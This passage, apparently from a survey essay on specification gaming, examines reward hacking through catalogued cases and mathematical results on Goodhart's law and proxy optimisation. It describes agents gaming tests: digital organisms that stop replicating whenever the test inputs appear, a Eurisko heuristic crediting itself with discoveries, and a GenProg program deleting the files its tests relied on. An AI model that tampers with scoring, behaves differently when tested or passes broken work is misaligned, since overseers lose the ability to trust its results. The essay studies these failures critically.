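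Falling over scored well because it moved a tall creature's centre a long way. When a uniform tower 10 metres tall topples around its foot, its centre moves 5 metres horizontally, which gives an average speed of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall would score twice as much, without any muscles or control. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he began to reward movement.

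Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a misspecified fitness function, but it could go in either category, because speed is a reasonable measure of locomotion and the fault lay mostly in a starting position that gave tall creatures free energy. Sims's swimmers exploited a clearer flaw in the simulator. It calculated movement in small steps, and the errors added up when something moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and used the energy from these errors to swim at high speed.

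In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, contestants wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The intended goal was good play, and the measure was matches won. One entry used a neural network that could name squares at enormous distances, and it evolved to open with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Storing every square of a board a million squares wide and a million high would require a trillion entries, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

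The best-known recent example is a game of hide-and-seek that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. One team earned reward for hiding and the other for finding them. The researchers hoped the agents would invent strategies like those people might try. In an early version the space had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

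Both teams then improved as the researchers had hoped. Hiders blocked the entrances to their shelter with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Eventually the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and the simulator didn't require them to be standing on the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore keep pushing itself along. The hiders also exploited the simulator by pushing ramps through the corners of the play area at just the right angle, so that the seekers could no longer use them. The reward matched the rules of hide-and-seek quite well, but the researchers had not specified that the players should obey ordinary physics.

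In early experiments on the StarCraft challenge without extra rewards for damage, the researchers saw the reward rising and assumed that their agents were learning to win battles. Jakob Foerster recalls that the agents had instead left the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and won for them.

The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a weakness in the environment. They add that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalised agents for handing over control. The two categories are therefore more useful for choosing a repair than for classifying behaviour, because the same behaviour can fall into either category depending on how it was repaired.

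In NetHack, a game of dungeon exploration, Martin Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to fight its way down to a character called the Oracle. The environment recorded a success when the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Their agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, far better than earlier methods, but it stayed on the top level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, and every monster's appearance kept changing. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

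Charles Ofria's digital organisms got past a test meant to keep them from replicating faster. He was studying how organisms withstand harmful mutations, and he had the system measure each new mutant's replication speed in isolation and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared.

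Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survived, it could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by comparing each organism with its ancestors while it lived in the normal environment. The organisms were short self-copying programs with no awareness of being watched. They evolved this behavior because selection removed those that looked fast during the test.

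Leaks of this kind also occur outside simulators. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design a physical circuit that would produce a steady wave at 25,000 cycles a second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. They rewarded any measurable signal, and gave a higher score if it had the right frequency and stayed steady for two thousandths of a second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Those waves were stable enough over that short time to pass the test.

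### Tampering in Eurisko and GenProg

The agents in the cases so far left the scoring mechanism alone or, at most, fed it misleading information. An early exception is Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave each one a number for its worth. A heuristic gained worth when the program credited it with a valuable discovery. Lenat noticed that the worth of one new heuristic had risen almost to the maximum. He found that whenever the program made a promising discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

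Lenat wanted Eurisko's heuristics to lead to discoveries, and he rewarded those that the record credited with discoveries. One heuristic changed the record, much like a library robot that writes a higher figure in the scan log, so this was reward tampering. It could do this because Eurisko's heuristics could modify their own program, including any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually put some of the code in a protected section that the heuristics could not change. The account is Lenat's own, but he had no obvious reason to invent a fault in his program.

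Lehman and colleagues describe a later case involving GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and without them the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

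In another experiment with GenProg, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. Evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This program hacked the reward by exploiting a gap in the tests while leaving them intact, whereas the program that deleted the files tampered with the reward.

### The tank story

For decades, people have told a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted its test photographs perfectly but failed when the army tried it on new ones. Somebody then noticed that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

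Versions of the story differ on which photographs were sunny, when it happened and who ran the project. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, looked for the original study, could not find one, and concluded that the story is probably a legend. He also compiled a list of better-sourced alternatives, one of the lists that Krakovna merged into hers.

The tank story has probably lasted because it is plausible, and similar things do happen. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no internal connections and made no use of most of their sensory inputs. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by eating every other object. This strategy stopped working when they shuffled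 the order. The case is a much better example than the tank story because the account comes from people who ran the experiment and includes both the cause and the fix.

The other cases also vary in how well they are documented. OpenAI's researchers described the boat and the hide-and-seek agents firsthand and published recordings of them. The account of the soccer robot rests on a few sentences that one team passed on to another, so it is quite believable but weak evidence.

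### What a catalogue can and cannot count

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. CoastRunners, for example, shows that an agent can outscore people without doing what they wanted. A large collection also shows the range of forms a failure can take, which is useful to designers. Any one loophole looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out, but it is harder to believe that one would have foreseen all sixty. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias before judging the researchers.

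Collections of examples can't show how often agents game their rewards. Krakovna's 60 examples would amount to one task in ten if researchers had trained agents on 600 tasks, but one in ten thousand if they had trained them on 600,000. Nobody knows the total, because nobody collects the runs in which an agent did the task as intended. The collectors also chose cases for being surprising, and the 2018 group published about one anecdote for every three submissions it received.

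The bias runs in both directions. Cases go unrecorded when researchers fix a bug without reporting it, and some gaming must go unnoticed because nobody watched the agent. The collections may therefore make gaming look more or less common than it is, and they don't contain the information needed to tell which.

Some claims in the collections go further than the cases support. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that moved on its hips and a six-legged one that walked on its elbows, after researchers searched for gaits in which the feet rarely or never touched the ground. They take the resemblance as evidence that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception for AI agents". Two similar surprises show that different training methods can arrive at similar solutions, but they cannot establish a rule about agents in general. Lehman and colleagues are more careful,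 writing that selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, without claiming how often it happens across all experiments.

The individual accounts also give little idea of how often gaming happens. Krcah's towers appeared "occasionally", and the organisers do not report how many times he ran the experiment. The 40 percent in NetHack is the rate at which trained agents collected the reward, not how often training on that reward would end in the same trick. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. This would be an improvement, but it would still measure surprise, and experienced researchers may no longer find gaming surprising.

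In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function and applied them to rewards from published research on self-driving cars. They found flaws almost everywhere. Because they chose which rewards to check before knowing the outcome, their results are better evidence of how common bad rewards are than a collection of anecdotes. The results don't show how many of those rewards would lead to gaming, since a flaw does no harm until an agent learns to exploit it.

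## Mathematical results on proxies and goals

Unlike a collection of past cases, a proof can show which flawed rewards will cause trouble next, because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has tried. Its usefulness depends on those assumptions, and most of the results below rest on at least one that is doubtful for real systems.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands an earlier list by Garrabrant and splits the law into four variants. It describes a regulator, such as a government or a designer, who has a goal they cannot act on directly and uses a metric in its place.

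In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average but unlikely to be the best.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how much damage goes with each reading will underestimate the damage in a storm.

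In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Grades usually reflect what pupils have learned, but pupils learn nothing more when a teacher simply raises their grades. The variant also applies to reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length. Training against it would then produce longer answers that are no better.

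Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In the standard example, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this story as possibly untrue.

The litter dolphin fits this last variant, adversarial Goodhart, and specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The regulator offers an incentive, and the agent starts to change some cause of the metric that had always been constant. In this case, that cause was the number of pieces per sheet of paper, which stayed at one until the dolphin began tearing the sheets. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the effect is also a form of causal Goodhart, so the categories overlap. "Adversarial" here means only that the agent's goals differ from the regulator's and doesn't imply that the dolphin was hostile.

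Gao, Schulman and Hilton use the word more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect to see this in their experiments because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do it, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

The four variants are useful for diagnosis but don't quantify the loss, which is easy to calculate in the regressional case.

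### When the error is normal

An employer wants to hire the best of several candidates but can see only their test scores. Each candidate's score is *M* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the candidate's true value and *E* is the test's error. Assume *V* and *E* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

*V* and *E* have the same distribution and add up to the score *M*, so by symmetry they have the same expected value once the score is known. Those expected values add up to *M*, so the employer should expect the candidate's true value to be *M*/2.

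The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. The employer should therefore expect about 2.3 of the top score to be true value and the other 2.3 to be luck.

| Number of candidates | Expected top score | Expected true value of the top scorer | Expected true value of the best candidate |
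| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On average, the top scorer's true value is lower than their score, and the shortfall grows as the employer tests more people, but so does the true value of the person hired. A noisier test reduces this gain without reversing it. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the expected true value is a tenth of the score, and the top scorer among 1,000 has a true value of about 1.0 on average.

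Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, because it affects every inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* says it seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' theorem gives the right correction. Both descriptions are fair. Halving every score removes the disappointment, but the same candidate still comes top. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 gives an expected true value of 2, while a score of 3.5 with an error variance of 0.25 gives 2.8, so the employer should hire the candidate with the lower score.

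### When the error has a heavy tail

The employer kept gaining because normally distributed errors are extremely rarely large. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, have much heavier tails than the bell curve, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly. In a heavy-tailed version of the example, *V* stays the same, but one candidate in *x*² has an error above *x*, for every *x* above 1. One in a hundred then has an error above 10, and one in ten thousand has an error above 100.

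Among ten candidates, the largest error is typically about 4, so a high true value can still decide who comes top. Among 1,000, the largest error is nearly 40, while the best true value is only about 3.2. Among a million, the largest error is around 1,200 and the best true value is still below 5. The top scorer is then almost always the person with the largest error. Because the error is independent of *V*, this person's true value is close to a random draw. It averages less than 0.1 with 1,000 candidates, compared with 2.3 when the error was normal, and less than 0.01 with a million. Testing a few people helps, but testing many brings the top scorer's average true value back towards 0, the average for a candidate picked at random.

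The most likely explanation of a very high score differs between the two cases. With normal errors, a score of 20 most likely comes from a true value of 10 and an error of 10, because that combination is far more probable than a value or an error of 20 alone. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 occurs once in 400 candidates and a true value near 20 almost never occurs, so the high score is evidence of little besides a large error.

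*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that *V* and *E* are independent, that *V* has a finite average, that *E* is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail), and that the tail of *V* is lighter than that of *E* by a sufficient margin. Under these conditions, as the employer raises the pass mark, the expected true value of those who pass returns to the average of the whole population. If the tail of *E* is instead lighter than any exponential curve and *V* has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

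In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the same model, in which the proxy is the sum of goal and error, and examined how well proxy and goal correlate among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. If the error is normally distributed, the law is only very weak, and the correlation fades extremely slowly. In one intermediate case, with a bounded goal and an exponential error, selection improves the goal for a while and then has no further effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative.

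They also give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy correlates with the goal at 0.99 across all candidates, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under their formula for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to select about one candidate in 50 billion. A high correlation in ordinary data is therefore little reassurance by itself, because it mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, while selection depends on the tail.

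When the error is independent of the goal, overly strict selection loses what gentler selection would have gained, but it does no worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependence can be much more damaging. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. Selecting for the highest scores then selects for terrible outcomes, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

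Independence is the weakest assumption in this group of results. Kwa and colleagues believe that practice violates it, and they show how little it takes to undo the good news about light tails. Let *V* be standard normal again, and let the test make normal errors with a variance of 4 for candidates whose *V* is between −1 and 1 and no errors for anyone else. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of *V*. Yet an extreme score now almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a large error, because a truly extreme *V* is so much rarer. Expected *V* stops improving. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, since a middling candidate near the top of the range needs slightly less luck, but the lesson is the same.)

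*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) takes up the distinction between weak and strong versions and aims to formalise the law without assuming that a proxy's errors are independent of the goal. Even with a more general theorem, someone would still have to find out how a real proxy's errors depend on the goal, which is difficult in practice.

### Can a proxy be safe for every policy?

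Selecting among fixed candidates is simpler than reinforcement learning, in which a policy can mix actions in endless ways. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can raise a proxy reward with no risk of lowering the true one. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise. A switch that leaves either expected reward unchanged does not make the pair hackable. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are allowed.

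The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values it less. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as cleaning each room is all or nothing. Any gain on the proxy then gives the owner at least one more clean room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

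This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while a second never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60 percent of the time. Switching from the first to the second raises the expected proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.6 but cuts the expected true reward from 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. Rewards must depend only on the current step. The theorem considers all stationary policies, which choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. If two reward functions are unhackable over all these policies, then either they are equivalent, meaning that they rank every policy in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning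 that it gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial exception, but the formal result includes both. Neither exception is much use to a designer, because a trivial proxy gives no guidance and an equivalent one has to rank all policies exactly right.

A simpler version of the proof applies to policies with memory. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. We can rescale the rewards so that the worst policy is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. A robot can toss a coin at the start and follow either the best or the worst policy from then on, which is worth 0.5 on both rewards. Suppose another policy is worth 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. Switching from that policy to the coin toss raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that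 the rewards are unhackable. With other odds, the same argument shows that every policy must have the same value on both rescaled rewards.

A stationary policy can't base later actions on an earlier coin toss, so the full theorem uses geometry. A policy's expected reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. It is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by its reward. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which value rises at a steady rate. Suppose the proxy is metres east, and the true reward is metres east plus metres north. A step of one metre east and two metres south raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. Whenever two rewards point in different directions, some small step like this one raises one and lowers the other, so only rewards that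 point the same way are safe, and those are equivalent.

The argument applies only when the set of policies contains an open region, so that a small step in any direction stays inside the set. Many natural restrictions still leave such a region, including considering only policies that come close to the best proxy reward or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The argument does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, because their points are isolated. In a finite set, a designer can turn the direction of the reward slightly without changing the order of any two policies, and keep turning until two of them tie. The resulting proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the original reward, and it does not reverse the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy exists for any reward and any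 finite set in which at least two policies differ in their visit counts.

An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and for any order in which a reward can rank them, only one pair can tie without making the whole reward trivial. A safe proxy there can therefore ignore only one distinction between policies, and which one depends on the true reward that the designer could not write down.

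The theorem shows only that a bad switch exists. It doesn't establish how likely training is to make that switch or how large the loss would be, and the loss could be tiny. The definition of hackability also counts reversals that nobody would worry about. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though, as Skalse and colleagues observe, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, but still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable, but showing that they cannot be safely optimized would also require some account of which policies training reaches.

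A more recent survey from Fudan University, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis, but does not prove it. According to the hypothesis, training reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, get the same score. Strong optimisation then pushes a model towards whichever is easier to produce. The model and its evaluator may also adapt to each other in ways that preserve these blind spots.

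Skalse and colleagues would not call a score hackable just because two behaviours tie on it. The tie becomes a reversal when the worse behaviour is also easier. If a model can find a valid proof for 60 percent of problems but can fabricate one for all of them, switching to fabrication raises its score from 0.6 to 1 and lowers its true success from 0.6 to 0. This makes the hypothesis a plausible explanation of many cases. But Wang and colleagues go too far when they call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of compression, since they derive neither a theorem nor a rate from it.

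### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how large the loss can become when a proxy omits part of the goal. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, and a robot increases a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared limited resource, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

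They illustrate this with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

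Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100 and the true value is 16. As the system moves resources towards the two rewarded attributes, all four reach 5 and the true value rises to 20, the best possible. The proxy can still go up, so the system keeps moving resources until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The true value is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

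The designers' proxy worked well for the first part of this process because revenue and engagement were scarce, so improving them took away little diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of resource the sensitivity of an attribute. Here, sensitivity falls as the attribute grows, and once all four sensitivities are equal, at 5 each, moving resources between attributes no longer adds value.

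Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any chosen standard, the set of feasible states that meet it must be compact (closed and bounded), so changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the standard. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. If both conditions hold, a robot that fully pursues any proxy that always increases with its included attributes will eventually push the true value below the standard. Diminishing returns of the kind in the example, with some technical conditions, are enough to make the set compact.

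These conditions exclude many ordinary cases. The proof requires every cut in an omitted attribute to free resources for the others. In the content example, cuts stop freeing resources once an attribute reaches zero, and the true value never falls below 14.1. A robot that runs out of time or ability before it maximizes the proxy may also stop before the true value starts to fall. If the omitted attributes do not compete with the rewarded ones, the robot gains nothing by cutting them. The theorem is a strong warning about a system that controls a large share of some resource and never stops, but it is less relevant to a limited task in which the robot can barely affect what the proxy leaves out.

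The model also assumes that nobody intervenes. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax this assumption, they find two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute the proxy omits exactly where it was. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a true gain, but nobody knows how to enforce this for a long and partly unknown list of attributes. The second is for a person to keep updating the proxy to reward whichever attributes are currently most sensitive. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct the updates. In the content example, it would mean stopping or choosing new attributes when all four reached 5.

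### Where the true reward turns down

In the content example, the true value rose and then fell while the proxy kept rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the same curve can appear in reinforcement learning without any shared resource. The paper represents each policy as a point in the space of visit counts. These points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

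In the earlier example, the proxy counts metres east and the true reward counts metres east plus metres north. An algorithm that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest first goes due east, and every metre adds 1 to both rewards. Then it meets a slanting wall, one of the faces of the polytope. The fastest way further east is now along the wall, and every five metres along it take the algorithm three metres east and four metres south, which raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the true reward by 1.

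More generally, if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and the algorithm starts inside the polytope, the first stretch always improves the true reward. Each time the algorithm hits a new wall, it changes direction, and the true reward may start to fall. This risk is greater when the angle between the two rewards is larger, and it grows as training continues, because the proxy rises less and less over the same distance.

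That slowing also provides a stopping rule. A designer chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. The designer then stops when the proxy's gain per metre drops below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. In the example, the true angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.71. Walking east gains 1 per metre and is safe, but sliding along the wall gains 0.6, so the designer stops at the wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no reward within θ of the proxy can fall before that point.

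The proof depends heavily on θ. A designer who assumed an angle of 30 degrees would set the threshold at 0.5, carry on along the wall and lose true reward. An overly cautious designer could also lose out, because if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the wall would have forfeited the rest of the possible gain. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgements of the true reward, but someone who could obtain many of those would need a proxy less. The rule also requires the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

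They ran the calculation on small artificial problems, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. The true rewards were random, and the proxies blended the true reward with another random one. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward fell at some point as optimisation pressure increased. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but using it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

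The theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies to finite problems like these, so nearly all of the pairs must have been hackable, yet the true reward fell in only 19.3 percent of the experiments. This confirms that a hackable proxy can often be fully optimised without any fall in the true reward. The figure can't be used as an estimate for real rewards, because designers don't make their mistakes by blending in random numbers, and a learning system in a richer environment might find far more to exploit.

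### Staying close to the original model

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The hope is that the reward model is fairly accurate for the sort of text that the original model writes. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. To calculate it, take each possible output *x*, find the logarithm of its new probability *P*(*x*) divided by its old probability *Q*(*x*), and average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

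KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a model used to give some answer once in 1,000 tries and now gives it once in 100, while its other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is about 0.014. If it now gives that answer half the time, the divergence is about 2.8. Training adjusts the model to raise the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is.

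Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty offers no guarantee if the reward has a heavy tail under the original model. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model. If the true value has a light tail, such a policy's expected true value is hardly better than the original model's.

The policy behaves almost exactly like the original but, on rare occasions, gives an answer with an extremely high reward. The earlier error exceeds *x* once in *x*² times, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a million times. Raising that frequency to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the expected reward and produces a divergence of about 0.08. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when the errors are more extreme.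 With a normally distributed error, it requires more, because an error above 1,000 is so improbable that raising its frequency to one in a hundred would take a divergence of about 5,000.

As in the selection problem, light tails give a much better result. If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

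Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous, but text written by a language model is the more relevant test. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. If a policy produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time, its divergence would be about 13 and its reward would rise by only about 0.02. Two small reward models are weak evidence about the much larger ones in use today, and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

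Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the dangerous policies, because they are only one family among many that score well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which could still allow real improvement. A developer can also prevent this particular failure by capping the reward, which works where the size of an extreme reward carries no real information. A cap would be a mistake for a system that trades shares, because a huge profit would earn the same reward as one that only just reached the cap.

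The guarantee for light-tailed errors does not fit an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that true performance can decline as training pushes a reward model's score up. This should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that answers the reward model greatly overrates tend to have features that people actively dislike. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

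## Experiments that train systems on flawed rewards

Researchers who run a training experiment can choose the reward and measure the intended goal separately, so they can see how the two diverge. Catalogues of reported cases rarely allow this comparison, because most cases begin when somebody notices odd behaviour in a trained agent. Experiments have mostly examined how performance on the intended goal changes as optimisation pressure rises, and whether a system that learns to game one task starts to misbehave in others.

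### Larger agents on the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on a separate true reward. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

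In five of the nine cases, larger networks ended up with lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a change of strategy, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, cars on a slip road had to merge onto a busy highway. The agent controlled a few cars, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the agent was trained on a proxy, average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars can drive at 30 metres a second if nobody merges, and one merging car slows everyone to 27. Merging gives an average speed of 27, while stopping gives an average of 28.6 (20 cars at 30 and one at 0), so stopping scores higher on the proxy even though one car never arrives.

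The other four proxies caused no such fall as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose. More capability made things better here because the skill that raised the proxy also served the goal. (Some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.)

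Pan and colleagues also measured capability in ways other than network size, since a bigger network is not always more capable. In another version of Riverraid, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and reduced the true reward. More virus testing, which gave the COVID agent better information, also reduced the true reward slightly.

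Two of the five falls depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The COVID proxy included health and economic costs but not the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before many people were ill, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many health officials would call that a success. In the insulin case, the proxy was medical risk and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the "misaligned" plan. The merging case is much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would want the car to stay on the slip road.

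Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even for fully trained agents whose true reward had fallen. A designer who checked the correlation would have been falsely reassured, much as the theory of selection in the tail predicts. When the true reward falls suddenly, tests on smaller agents give little warning.

### Training against a reward model

Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards by hand, whereas in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI studied rewards that a model learns from comparisons. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,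 on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model itself. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell as they continued to optimise, and they found a formula for each curve:

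Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

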